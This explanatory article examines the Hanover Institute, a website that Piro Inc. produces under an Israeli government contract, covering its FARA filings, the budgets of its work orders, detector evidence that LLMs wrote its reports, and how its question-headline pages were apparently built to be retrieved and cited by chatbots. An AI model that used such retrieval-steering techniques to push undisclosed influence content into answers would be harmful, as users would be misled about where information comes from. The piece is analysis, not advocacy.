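# How the Hanover Institute tried to get its reports cited by AI chatbots

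## The campaign in outline, and how a chatbot answers from the web

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy is a website that publishes reports on Israel, Gaza and antisemitism. Piro Inc., a New York company, produces it under a contract for the Israeli government. The site began publishing on 6 August 2026 and had more than a hundred reports within about a week. None has a named author, and nearly all have a question as the headline, such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?" or "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?" People ask ChatGPT, Perplexity and similar chatbots questions like these, and the chatbots often search the web before they answer. Several news outlets concluded that Piro had designed the reports so that these chatbots would find them, cite them and pass their content on to users.

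Whether such a plan can work depends on how a chatbot picks the pages it reads. A shoe brand or any other government could use the same techniques, and readers can judge them without settling anything about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

### The parties and the dates

Four organisations appear in the records and the coverage. Piro, a small media production and advertising company, registered in June 2026 as an agent of Israel under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a US law that requires those working for foreign governments to disclose that work and file what they distribute. Its direct customer is Havas Media Germany, the Frankfurt arm of the French advertising group Havas. Havas in turn acts for the Israel Government Advertising Agency, known as LaPam. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), Piro named LaPam as the government branch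 it represents. The fourth organisation, Res, is a Seattle startup that offers to make organisations appear more often in AI-generated answers. Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* reports that Res built and ran the website, while Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* mentions only technical evidence that Res helped to create or host it.

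Piro and Havas signed their first work order on 30 April 2026, for a pilot programme of digital storytelling. In its own review of the filings, The Jerusalem Post found a second order, dated 20 July, for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative", which more closely matches what Hanover publishes. Reports began to appear on 6 August, though at least one may be older. Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) is dated 25 June and marked as updated on 6 August. Piro filed the first copies on 7 August, and the U.S. Department of Justice lists further batches up to 4 September.

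Politico broke the story on 14 August in its lobbying newsletter. *Incident 1659* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the incident to that day. More detailed articles followed, including Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots*, 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* and, on 21 August, Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026). *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026), published on the Israeli site ynet on 27 August, covered the results of a Guardian investigation, including the count in its title.

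Hanover discloses who pays for it. A notice at the foot of the site names Piro, Havas and LaPam and refers readers to the Justice Department. The Jerusalem Post found that elsewhere on the site the institute calls itself government-funded and for that reason declines to use the words "independent, nonpartisan or neutral". It asks readers to judge the work by its sources and methods. According to a statement quoted by 404 Media, it does not name its researchers because a finding should be judged by its sources and because the subject attracts harassment. Daniel Rosenberg, a co-founder of Piro, told Politico that Israel had hired the firm to publish "accurate, sourced facts" and to answer false claims about the country with information that readers can check.

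Critics respond that the site looks like a research institute but has little of the substance of one. Wullman, following the Guardian, writes that it has no apparent legal existence and no physical address, and Responsible Statecraft calls the notice a small disclaimer. The notice is on the page itself, so someone who sees Hanover only as a link under a chatbot's answer may never read it.

### From a question to a cited answer

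A large language model (LLM), the program behind a chatbot, writes text by predicting what comes next. On its own, it can draw only on what it learned in training. A retrieval-based chatbot also searches the web for the question's subject, reads some of the pages it finds and writes its answer from them. Chatbot companies keep most of the details of this procedure private, but they publish enough of an outline to follow one question from start to finish.

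One example is the question "Is the IDF the world's most moral army?", about the Israel Defense Forces. Hanover has a report with almost exactly that headline. The phrase "most moral army" is much older than the site. Zeteo's *Most Moral Army?* describes it as an unofficial motto of the Israeli military, which prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu and a series of defence ministers and commanders have championed.

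A chatbot may answer without searching the web, in which case a page published last week cannot affect the answer. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also turn on search manually. A question about an old slogan does not obviously need current information. When The Jerusalem Post put a version of that question to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, the answer used no sources.

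**Query rewriting.** If the chatbot does search, it usually turns the user's question into different search queries, a step called query rewriting. OpenAI gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT might first send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", review the results, and then send a narrower query, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". It may also include the user's approximate location or facts saved from earlier conversations. Google, whose search engine now also writes AI answers, uses the term "query fan-out" for a set of related queries that the model generates at once. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might produce separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention.

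The question about the army could be split into several queries in the same way. One might keep the slogan ("IDF most moral army claim"), another might be about the military's code of ethics, and a third about opinion polls. These are guesses, since the real queries depend on the system and can differ between users. A publisher's headline that repeats the user's question word for word helps in the search only to the extent that the rewritten query keeps those words. One question can also give several pages from the same site a chance to appear, each under a different query.

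**Search.** The queries go to a search engine, either the chatbot company's own or a partner's. For business and university customers, OpenAI may pass them to Microsoft's Bing. The engine searches its index, a stored copy of the web built beforehand, so a page missing from the index cannot appear in the results. To be eligible for ChatGPT's results, a website has to let OpenAI's crawler, OAI-SearchBot, visit it. The pages the search returns are the candidate pages, whether or not the answer cites them.

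Other publications cover the same subject as Hanover's report, and a search on the slogan could return any of them. In September 2023 the Institute for National Security Studies, an Israeli think tank, published *Is the IDF the Most Moral Military in the World?* (Harlap, 2023), which has nearly the same headline as Hanover's report and disputes the idea that an army can be kept apart from politics. An explainer from Unpacked also opens with the question and says it can't be answered with a yes or a no. Zeteo's article, based on an interview with a retired Israeli military official, attacks the slogan. *Should Moral Considerations be Brought to Bear in Foreign and Security Policy?*, from the Jewish People Policy Institute in Jerusalem, presents survey research.

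**Selection.** The chatbot then chooses which part of the search results to use. OpenAI discloses little about this step. It says that ChatGPT ranks results by "multiple factors" meant to find relevant and reliable information, and that no site is guaranteed a place. Google says its systems review specific information from the retrieved pages. A page can therefore be selected because of one usable passage.

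The choice of source can change the facts in a chatbot's answer as well as its tone. Responsible Statecraft says Hanover's report cites a 2022 poll in which 47% of Israeli Jews believed that the IDF was the world's most moral army. In what seems to be the same poll, by JPPI, 47% found the claim "highly accurate", and three in four agreed with it to some degree. A chatbot could therefore link to a respectable-looking source and report that a little under half of Israeli Jews agreed, if it used the summary, or about three quarters, if it used JPPI's own page.

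**Writing and citing.** Finally, the model receives the chosen text together with the question and writes an answer, usually a few paragraphs of continuous prose, with links to its sources, called citations. Calcalist sees this step as the main difference from an ordinary search engine, because the user gets one synthesised answer instead of a list of competing sources, and the material behind that answer may gain influence. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong, and advises users to open and check them. A funding notice at the foot of a page may be left out of the answer. Responsible Statecraft, citing an investigation by the news site Drop Site into an earlier set of pro-Israel websites, writes that chatbots often cited those sites without flagging where they came from.

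A page has to get through all of these steps, so the chances multiply. To use invented numbers, suppose that a chatbot searches the web eight times in ten when asked the army question, that Hanover's report is among the candidate pages in half of those searches, and that the chatbot cites the report in a quarter of the cases where it is a candidate. The report then appears in one answer in ten (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.1). Piro can't control whether ChatGPT searches, but it can try to raise the second number by publishing pages that match many likely queries, and the third by writing them in a form that the system tends to pick.

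In The Jerusalem Post's own trial of the question, Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover, while Claude and Gemini did not cite it.

### Retrieval and training

A page can also affect a chatbot's answer if it was in the model's training data. To train an LLM, a developer gathers an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the numbers inside the model until it predicts that text well. Each page usually changes those numbers only slightly, and its effect is mixed with that of everything else on the same subject. The finished model can then repeat what it learned without searching the web or providing a link.

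A chatbot can retrieve a page as soon as a search engine has indexed it, and can no longer do so once the page has left the index. Training is slower, because developers normally finish collecting text months before they release a model, but taking a page offline does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Retrieval is also far easier to observe from outside, since the answer often displays the link.

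In Hanover's first weeks, chatbots probably retrieved its reports from the web rather than learning them in training. On 14 August, eight days after the site began publishing, Politico reported that ChatGPT and Perplexity were citing it. Eight days is too short for a developer to collect the reports, train a model on them and release it. Calcalist also distinguishes influencing what a chatbot retrieves from retraining or modifying the model. Politis adds that the citations Politico reported do not prove that any model was trained on the material.

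The coverage does not always distinguish between a chatbot finding the reports through search and a model absorbing them in training. Responsible Statecraft mentions "LLM poisoning" as a name for the practice, but researchers mostly use that term for tampering with training data. Wullman is more careful and writes that AI systems might discover, cite and "potentially" absorb the reports. Models could still absorb them if their developers collect training text after August 2026. Detecting this would require questioning such a model with search switched off and comparing its answers with those of a model from before the launch. Any difference could still have come from the many other pages written on the same subject in the meantime.

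Training also affects retrieval. A model rewrites the query and reads the results, and what it learned in training about how a trustworthy source looks can influence which pages it uses. A publisher who wants citations this month can treat those tendencies as fixed and write to suit them.

### Generative engine optimization

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means shaping web content so that chatbots are more likely to find, cite or repeat it. Piro sells a version of it to companies as "AI Story Optimization", and Res works in the same market. Gizmodo remarks that the product Piro is promoting in this case seems to be a country rather than a consumer good such as toothpaste or laundry detergent.

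The name follows the older term "search engine optimization", the practice of shaping pages so that they rank high in search results. The two practices overlap a good deal because a retrieval-based chatbot begins with a search. A page that search engines cannot read, or that they rank low, is unlikely to become a candidate page.

Search engine optimization and generative engine optimization (GEO) differ in what happens after the search. With search engine optimization, a publisher wants users to click through to its site, which competes for a place in a list that users look over before choosing. With GEO, the publisher can succeed without any visits, provided that its wording or figures get into the chatbot's answer. Passages therefore compete with each other as much as whole pages do. The publisher also can't see the search queries the chatbot rewrites from the user's question, so it has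 to guess at them or ask the chatbot the same thing many times and watch what it cites.

GEO changes web pages without changing the model. Scott Stouffer, founder of the firm Market Brew, told Axios for *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*, an article about a related Israeli contract, that it is a misconception that anyone can persuade AI systems directly. He said a publisher can structure and source its information so that the systems are more likely to retrieve it.

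GEO is not deceptive in itself. A hospital that puts a plain answer at the top of a page about measles is doing a form of GEO, and this helps patients. Google and OpenAI both publish advice for website owners who want to appear in AI answers. Signs of GEO on Hanover's site are therefore evidence about its intended audience. Whether the site misleads anyone is a separate question that depends on what the reports contain and how the institute presents itself.

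### What the different kinds of evidence can show

The claims about Hanover are of several sorts, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

Piro's filings do not establish whether it intended to influence chatbots. Its June registration describes its task as "strategic communications and media relations services", and the attached work order mentions content for digital and social media platforms. Neither mentions chatbots, but this settles little. The forms tell registrants to describe their activities fully, yet Piro gave one general sentence, which could cover work on chatbots as easily as work on videos. Politis reports that the filings for an earlier contract in the same Havas network, by contrast, referred openly to influencing what GPT-style systems say. For Piro, the evidence of intent has to come from what the company advertises elsewhere and from what it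 published.

The published pages are better evidence, because anyone can inspect how Piro made them. Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026), for instance, has a question as its headline and begins the answer in the first sentence. That would be convenient for a person arriving from Google as well as for a chatbot. Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, told Responsible Statecraft that the site seemed designed to reach Americans through search engines or chatbots, and most features of the pages fit either purpose. A file called llms.txt, which 404 Media found on the site, is stronger evidence that chatbots were a target, because such a file describes a website's content for AI systems and is of no use to human visitors.

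Experiments can test whether pages built this way get more citations than others. A researcher changes one feature of a set of pages and compares how often a chatbot cites the altered and original versions. Hanover's own pages can't be used to settle the question, because nobody can see how often chatbots would have cited the same reports in a different form. The experimental results apply to Hanover only to the extent that its pages and the chatbots of August 2026 resemble those in the experiment.

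Tests of live chatbots come closest to measuring the effect, but they are easy to overinterpret. Answers vary from one run to the next. Perplexity used Hanover heavily when the Jerusalem Post tested it, but not at all when Novara Media asked similar questions the same month. A citation also shows only that the chatbot linked the page, and the answer might have been much the same without that page if the other candidate pages held the same facts. To find out how much Hanover's report changed the reply about the most moral army, a tester would need to compare Perplexity's answers with and without the report among its candidate pages, repeating each test often enough to tell a real difference from ordinary variation.

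## What the contracts and Justice Department filings show

Most of what the public knows about Hanover's backers comes from documents that Piro had to file. FARA allows people in the United States to promote a foreign government's interests if they disclose it. According to what appears to be a copy of the Justice Department's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the law's central purpose is transparency, so that the government and the public know when foreign agents are the source of information meant to influence American opinion, policy or laws, and can judge it accordingly.

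### What a registrant has to disclose

An agent must register within ten days of becoming one, and before doing any work in that role. The registrant names its "foreign principal", meaning the foreign government or other foreign client it acts for, and attaches the contract. It must also state who owns it, what money it has received and how it plans to reach people. Every partner, employee or subcontractor who does more than clerical work for the client files a separate short form. The registrant must also file copies of its "informational materials", which can be anything from a book to a web page, and label them conspicuously. It then files a report every six months, using the U.S. Department of Justice's *Supplemental Statement* (2026).

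Anyone can read these forms, and people sign them under penalty of perjury. That makes them better evidence than a press statement, although the registrant still chooses the wording.

### From LaPam to Piro

Piro registered with the US Department of Justice on 2 June 2026 under the number 7732. Its forms list Havas Media Germany, acting for LaPam, as its principal. Piro named two officials it deals with, Eran Shayovitch and Guy Getz, but left out their titles, which the form also asks for. It answered yes when asked whether its work would include "political activities". Under FARA, that term covers anything meant to influence part of the US public on American policy or on a foreign government's interests, so the answer does not imply a role in elections.

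Israel has often hired American firms through Havas. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025) described three newly formed companies that had all taken on Israeli contracts through Havas that year. Malouf's *Why is Havas Working On Unethical PR for the Israeli Government?* quotes a long Politico passage reporting that Havas runs most of Israel's FARA-registered influence work in the United States.

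Piro, Inc.'s *Registration Statement* (2026) describes the firm as a New York corporation founded in 2010, with no outside investors. Daniel Rosenberg and Timothy Piper each own half of it and run it as co-presidents. They and Carlos Cruz work on the Israeli account. On the U.S. Department of Justice's *Short Form Registration Statement* (2026), Piper reported working part-time for a salary that does not depend on this client alone. The department also lists a short form for Ashira Solomon, filed on 19 August, but does not describe her work.

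In June, Piro, Inc. expected to reach the general public, in English, through websites, social media and short-form video. On the form, it wrote "to be determined" for the web addresses and named only Havas as helping to prepare or distribute the material. It did not mention the Hanover Institute or Res, the startup that was later involved in the website.

Piro registered 33 days after the date on its agreement with Havas. Whether it kept to the ten-day rule depends on when it became an agent. The agreement doesn't settle this, because all its dates are subject to execution and client approval. Piro declared on 2 June that it had not yet done any registrable work for Israel, received any money or distributed any material.

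### Two work orders worth $1 million

The order of 30 April 2026, for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot", comes to $900,000. Havas divided it as follows.

| Budget line | Amount |
|---|---|
| Strategy and content development, including audience research and scriptwriting | $190,000 |
| Production oversight and creative direction | $80,000 |
| Video production costs, including crews, on-camera talent, locations, editing and music | $400,000 |
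| Distribution advice and programme evaluation | $95,000 |
| Strategy and media consultation | $35,000 |
| Measurement and analytics | $100,000 |

This is mainly a budget for making videos. Production and its supervision take up more than half of it, and no line covers a website or written research. The order also provides for dividing the audience into segments, designing a "test architecture", producing several variants of the content and hiring an outside firm to measure the results. Piro and Havas seem to have planned to compare how different versions of a message performed. Some of the strategy money could have paid for early work on Hanover, but the order does not mention the institute. Malouf, citing Responsible Statecraft, writes that Piro was "paid US$900,000 for the work", which goes well beyond what this document supports.

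The $100,000 order for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative" is a much closer match. According to The Jerusalem Post, it hires Piro for research, editorial development, production and distribution planning on behalf of Israel's Foreign Ministry, which the June forms do not mention. The content is to be "accurate, substantiated, and accessible" and to cover Israel and other subjects that the client and the ministry identify. The order splits the fee into two monthly instalments of $50,000.

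Piro later connected this money to the website. Its August filings describe more than a dozen Hanover articles as part of the $100,000 campaign, according to the Politico passage that Malouf quotes. The filings describe the campaign's focus as "factual, source-supported informational materials intended to educate the U.S. public".

News outlets disagree about the date of this order. 404 Media refers to an invoice filed on 20 June, while the Post describes a work order dated 20 July that Piro filed on 29 July. The Post is almost certainly right, because Everything-PR, a trade publication that cites the exhibit itself, gives the same two July dates. 404 Media also gives the 20th, so it may have written the wrong month. "Invoice" is doubtful too, because Havas headed the April document "Work Order", and an order sets out what a client agrees to pay without showing that it has paid.

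Some of Hanover's reports are dated before the July order. Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026) is dated 26 June and marked as updated on 6 August, and it lists four more reports from 25 and 26 June as related research. Work on the reports may have begun before the order, perhaps under the pilot, or the dates may be unreliable, since a publisher can put any date on a web page. The available filings are consistent with either explanation.

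On 22 July, two days after the date of the order, a subcontractor named Hai Tran also registered. The Post reports that Tran listed the role as "Digital Strategist" and the pay as a flat fee of $50,000, half the value of the July order. Tran described the work only as support for Piro's services to Havas and LaPam. The filings do not establish that any of it concerned Hanover, although the timing suggests a connection.

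### What the filings leave open

Like the June filings, the July order does not mention chatbots, at least in the Post's detailed account. Calcalist nevertheless writes that, according to "the documents", the articles were intended as material for AI systems to process. Calcalist may be referring to the contract of another Havas subcontractor, Clock Tower X, which does name GPT systems, according to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026).

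The filings also do not show that Piro received the full $1 million or that it devoted either order entirely to Hanover. As the Post points out, they do not identify the institute's researchers or founder, or any videos or other websites the pilot produced. Piro's report on its first six months as a registrant, from June to the beginning of December 2026, may clarify some of this.

Hanover states that every report goes to the Justice Department. The department's list of Piro's informational materials had reached number 60 by 4 September, but Wullman, following the Guardian, counts 124 reports by 14 August. The study of explainer videos has a file to itself, so if the department had every report by early September, some of the other files would have to contain several reports each.

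### How Piro and the institute describe the work

Piro has described the work in much the same way throughout. Rosenberg's statement to Politico about "accurate, sourced facts", which Novara Media also quotes, closely matches the language of the July order and the August filings. In it, Rosenberg responds to the charge of spreading falsehoods but does not address whether Piro wrote for chatbots. A publisher can also mislead with accurate facts by choosing which ones to include. Havas and Hanover did not respond to Politico, and neither Piro nor Hanover responded to 404 Media.

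The disclosure was on the site almost from the start. In the copy of the explainer study that Piro filed on the evening of 7 August, the notice says the material is "distributed by Piro, Inc. on behalf of Havas Media Germany GmbH", which in turn acts for LaPam. It appears at the very end of the page, below a newsletter form and long menus of topics and formats. The notice names LaPam, an Israeli government agency, but does not state that Israel pays for the work. The institute explains that elsewhere on the site.

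Porath (2026) reports in *Israel's flailing chatbot army* that the website originally claimed to have no external funding. The filed copy does not rule this out, but it shows that any such claim either was removed within about a day of the launch on 6 August or appeared on another page while the notice was already in place.

The institute says it leaves out authors' names because of the risk of harassment and because it wants readers to judge the sources. Its About page also calls unsigned work "the convention at institutional publishers", as 404 Media reports. The institute adds that the material is not anonymous, because the notice and the public register name the company responsible for distributing it. The concern about harassment is plausible given the subject. The appeal to convention is weaker, since research institutes often sign their work. The Institute for National Security Studies,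 for example, put an author's name on its article about the "most moral army" slogan. Naming Piro tells readers whom to hold responsible, but not whether the writers have any expertise.

Hanover declines to call itself independent. But according to AIthropology Lab's *לייצר את המקור כדי לייצר את התשובה* (2026), a Hebrew commentary on the case, the institute says its funder does not choose topics, review drafts or approve conclusions before publication. This is hard to reconcile with the July order, which, in the Post's account, lets the client and the ministry identify subjects. The April order also pays Piro to manage a "content review and approval process", but it mostly concerns video and does not specify who approves the content.

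Both accounts could be true if the ministry named broad subjects, such as antisemitism or the war in Gaza, and left Piro to decide on individual headlines and findings. Even so, a company that Israel pays to influence the American public would be making those decisions. LaPam might not need to read drafts from a contractor that already knows what its client wants.

### The label "fake think tank"

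Hanover shows no staff, address or legal form, all of which a think tank normally has. Wullman reports that its terms of use refer to the laws of "the state in which the Institute is established" without naming the state. The institute nevertheless puts its name on the copyright line of its pages. Its website also describes an "original founder" who, at age ten, asked an Auschwitz survivor about the numbers on his arm. The site does not identify the founder, so readers can't check the story, though it may well be true.

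Malouf, who runs a communications firm, argues that Hanover looks like a legitimate American think tank and that this is deceptive. He thinks it breaches the principles of transparency and truthfulness that professional public relations bodies promote. He quotes the disclosure in his article but gives it little weight.

The disclosure does count against the label, because a front organisation usually hides its sponsor. Many real institutes also receive government money, so that alone doesn't make an institute fake. Some of the reports also have substance. For the explainer study, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy searched YouTube from a US location, kept the 40 most-viewed results and analysed the 36 that had English captions. It found that 19 of the videos stated a verdict on a disputed question in their own voice. Of the 50 verdicts counted, 30 agreed with the Palestinian narrative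 and 19 with the Israeli one. The study quotes many of the verdicts with the name of the channel, so readers could look them up, and it has a section on its limitations.

It is reasonable to call the organisation fake, since nobody has shown that an institute exists apart from the website and Piro's contract. The word doesn't fit the funding, which Piro has disclosed, and any particular report could be accurate even if the institute is fake. Hanover is better described as a government-funded publication that a media company presents as a think tank.

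## How so many reports were produced so fast

Piro's filings connect only five people to its Israeli account, yet the Hanover Institute published about as much text as five or six long books in its first nine days.

### The output of the first nine days

According to Wullman, the Guardian counted 124 reports published on the site between 6 and 14 August 2026, totalling more than 560,000 words. Well over half appeared on 12 and 13 August. The Jerusalem Post also checked the site and saw over 30 reports on each of those days, which agrees with the Guardian's figure.

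| Period | Reports | Words | Words per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 13 August | 73 | almost 354,000 | about 177,000 |
| The other seven days | 51 | about 206,000 | about 29,000 |
| All nine days | 124 | more than 560,000 | about 62,000 |

On 12 and 13 August, daily output was about six times as high as on the other days, yet the average report was longer (about 4,800 words, compared with 4,000). Human writers who suddenly had to work six times as fast would probably have written shorter reports.

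These are rates of publication, however, and Piro could have written the reports earlier. If one person can finish 1,000 words of sourced analysis a day, five people would need 112 working days to write 560,000 words, but only 106 calendar days passed between Piro's first agreement with Havas and 14 August. The volume therefore doesn't rule out human authors, but it would have taken a larger team than the filings show. American writers who did more than clerical work for the client should have registered too, although the register might not show writers abroad or at another company.

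Some of the reports seem to have existed before the launch. At least eight are dated from 25 June to 7 July, with a note that Hanover updated them on 6 August, the day the site began publishing. Wullman quotes the headline of one of them, Hanover Institute's *Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?* (2026), so the count of 124 probably includes these older reports. If the dates are genuine, Piro most likely drafted the reports in early summer and put them online together.

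Several of the older reports also present data that the Hanover Institute says it gathered itself. For *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026), the institute put the same 20 questions to ChatGPT and to Reddit's search. *Foreign Funding, Protests, or Size* (2026) compares records of foreign money, protest arrests and antisemitic incidents at 20 American universities. Many of the reports dated August instead summarise documents and figures that others had published, which takes less time. Piro may have started with a few original studies and moved to a faster method after the July work order.

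### What a report may have cost

If the July order's whole $100,000 paid for these 124 reports and nothing else, each cost about $806, or 18 cents a word. The real cost could be much higher or lower. The order also covers other services, and some of the money may not have gone to Hanover. Novara Media describes the articles as a $100,000 campaign, but the earlier $900,000 pilot may have paid for the reports dated June, which would raise the cost per report. Any reports published after 14 August under the same order would lower it.

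### Publishing after 14 August

Hanover kept publishing after the first nine days, but more slowly. In late August, 404 Media reported that the site was adding around a dozen articles every few days, compared with nearly 14 a day at the start. The U.S. Department of Justice lists new files from Piro on 23, 26 and 31 August and on 2 and 4 September. The total number of reports is unclear because later coverage did not update the count. In October, Porath still gave the figure for 6 to 14 August.

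The number of files does not reliably show the number of reports. By 14 August Piro had submitted 38 files, less than a third of the Guardian's 124. At least one was a repeat. Piro filed the Hanover Institute's *What Does the Documentary Record Show About Civilian Harm in Gaza?* (2026) on 7 August, then filed it again on 11 August after the institute updated it on 10 August.

One file can probably hold several reports. Piro seems to have put one report in each file in its first two batches, on 7 and 11 August. It then submitted a single file on 13 August and another on 14 August, each a day after the site had released more than 30 reports. The most likely explanation is that Piro had begun to combine each day's reports in one document. If those two files hold all 73 reports from 12 and 13 August, and the first 36 files hold 35 different reports, then 16 of the 124 reports are left over. Piro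 submitted 16 files on 23 August. The match may be a coincidence, but it means the register can be reconciled with the Guardian's count.

Piro also seems to have automated the filing, or at least uploaded the documents in bulk. The Justice Department stamped the first file of 7 August, Hanover Institute's *Which Antisemitic Narratives Are Gaining Search Attention?* (2026), at 6:13:00 p.m. It stamped file 25, Hanover Institute's *What Is the "End Game of Zionism" Concerning Palestinian Land?* (2026), at 6:13:31.

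### The evidence of AI writing

Two news outlets ran some of the reports through AI detectors, which estimate whether an LLM wrote a text. Responsible Statecraft tested 12 randomly chosen reports with GPTZero, which labelled all 12 as AI-written, 11 with high confidence and one with moderate. 404 Media tested three with Pangram, which labelled everything except the bibliographies as AI-written. 404 Media also says the images are AI-generated, but does not say how it established this.

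The institute acknowledges using AI for at least one task. For *How Gaza-War Headlines Name the Agent of Violence* (2026), it collected 1,976 headlines from 11 news outlets and had "a frontier model" sort them into six categories, based on whom each headline named as carrying out a violent act. The credit under one chart mentions an "Opus codebook pass", so the model was probably one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models.

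As a check, the institute had 401 of the headlines categorised a second time, and the two sets of labels agreed in 90% of cases. The study calls this second round independent but does not identify who or what carried it out. If the same model did both rounds, the 90% shows only that the model was consistent, since it could have made the same mistakes twice. The study describes AI as a tool for sorting data and does not mention using it to write the text, so the evidence for that comes from the detectors.

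### How the detectors work

GPTZero and Pangram are both neural networks that learned from examples of human and AI writing. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) explains in an appendix on detectors that Pangram is trained on human texts paired with AI texts that closely match them. Because both texts in a pair have the same subject, the network should rely on how a text is written.

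A detector calculates a score for each new text and labels the text as AI-written if the score reaches a certain threshold. Jabarian and Imas (2025) explain in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that choosing the threshold involves a trade-off. A higher threshold leads to fewer false positives (human texts labeled as AI) but more false negatives (AI texts labeled as human).

Pangram splits a long text into segments and scores each one before it gives an overall result, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). That explains how it could label Hanover's bibliographies differently from the rest of the reports. But a bibliography consists mostly of names and of titles that other people wrote, so the wording would still look human even if an LLM had compiled the list.

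### How often the detectors are wrong

For Hanover, false positives matter most, because they could make human-written reports look like AI. Recent evaluations found very few:

- Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages from four LLMs. Pangram made almost no errors of either kind on medium and long texts. GPTZero did less well overall, but they preferred it to a third product, Originality.ai, for users who mainly want to avoid false positives.
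- *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) gave both detectors 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent LLMs, and both labelled all 400 correctly.
- *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts.
- *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) recorded no false positives for a newer version of Pangram, which caught 96.7% of fully AI-written documents.

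There is less evidence of accuracy for GPTZero, which tested the larger sample of Hanover reports. A perfect result on 200 human texts is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. Even at that rate, GPTZero would wrongly flag only about two of 124 human-written reports. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false positives rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results. Responsible Statecraft's finding depends little on such results, since 11 of its 12 reports got the AI label with high confidence.

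These detectors mistake AI text for human text more often than the reverse. In the newspaper study, GPTZero labelled 108 of 500 articles as human that Pangram had labelled as AI, while the opposite happened with only 10. Nobody knows for certain whether AI wrote those articles, but Pangram's better record elsewhere suggests that GPTZero missed many of the 108. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), for example, ranked Pangram first and GPTZero second among seven detectors. Pangram is less reliable with text that an LLM has only rewritten. In the study of scientific abstracts, the share of such texts it missed ranged from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences.

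None of these evaluations used reports like Hanover's. The human texts included news, reviews, essays and scientific abstracts, and a dry, repetitive house style might confuse a detector in a way that those texts did not. If so, the detector could make the same mistake on all 12 reports, and the 12 results together would be little stronger evidence than one. This seems unlikely, since two detectors from different companies gave the same answer, but only a test on similar reports known to be written by people could rule it out.

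### From 12 reports to the whole site

If GPTZero would flag a share *p* of Hanover's 124 reports, the chance that it flags all 12 in a random sample is *p*¹². That chance is about 1 in 4,000 if *p* is 50%, and about 1 in 20 if *p* is 78%.

By the common statistical standard of 95% confidence, GPTZero would flag at least about 78% of the 124 reports, or roughly 97, and could easily flag all of them. Counting only the 11 reports it flagged with high confidence lowers the minimum to about 66%.

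The calculation requires a random sample. Responsible Statecraft says its sample was random but does not explain how it picked the reports. 404 Media does not call its three reports random, so they support the finding but do not improve the estimate. The sample also dates from the site's first weeks, so it can't show how Piro wrote later reports.

An LLM probably wrote most of the text on the site in August. A detector can't show what people contributed, such as choosing the questions, collecting sources or correcting drafts.

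### Repeated phrases and sources

The reports also often repeat one another, which helps explain how they were produced so fast. According to Wullman, the Guardian found that 55 of the 124 reports attribute figures to "a party to the events". In 20 reports, an accusation against Israel comes with the remark that no court has issued a final verdict. In the Hanover Institute's report on war crimes, for instance, this remark appears both under the headline and in the opening sentence.

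Hanover cites a 2022 study of antisemitic comments on the Facebook pages of British, French and German media 454 times in 88 reports, an average of about five per report. According to Responsible Statecraft, many reports end by connecting their topic to rising antisemitism, often with the same studies, and some of the 454 citations probably come from these endings. A writer who had researched each question separately would have had little reason to cite this study so often.

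Many headlines from August also follow the opening question with a phrase that begins "Reading the". On 10 August, Hanover Institute's *Was the Gaza Campaign Unrestrained Against an Undefended Population?* (2026) continued with "Reading the Counts Each Party Publishes", and Hanover Institute's *What Will Happen to Civilians in Gaza?* (2026) with "Reading the Counts Each Body Publishes". The reports dated June and July do not use this formula, which is another sign that Piro changed its method over the summer.

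Piro could also use the same research more than once. The "End Game of Zionism" report and Hanover Institute's *Does Israel's Government Promote a Jewish Supremacist Agenda?* (2026), both dated 7 August, rely on Israel's 2018 Nation-State Law and on official reviews. Individual reports are also repetitive, so 4,500 words require far less material than the length suggests. The headline study states five times, in nearly the same sentence, that Israel's share of the named actors "substantially tracks the real-world base rate", meaning that Israel was carrying out most of the operations.

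Templates alone are weak evidence of AI, since news agencies and human research teams use them too. A stock phrase can also be accurate every time it is used. Hanover applies "a party to the events" to both Israeli and Palestinian figures, as a consistent attribution rule would require. But together with the detector results, the repetition suggests that Piro gave an LLM a list of questions, a shared set of sources and fixed instructions on wording. This is an inference, because Piro has not publicly described its process.

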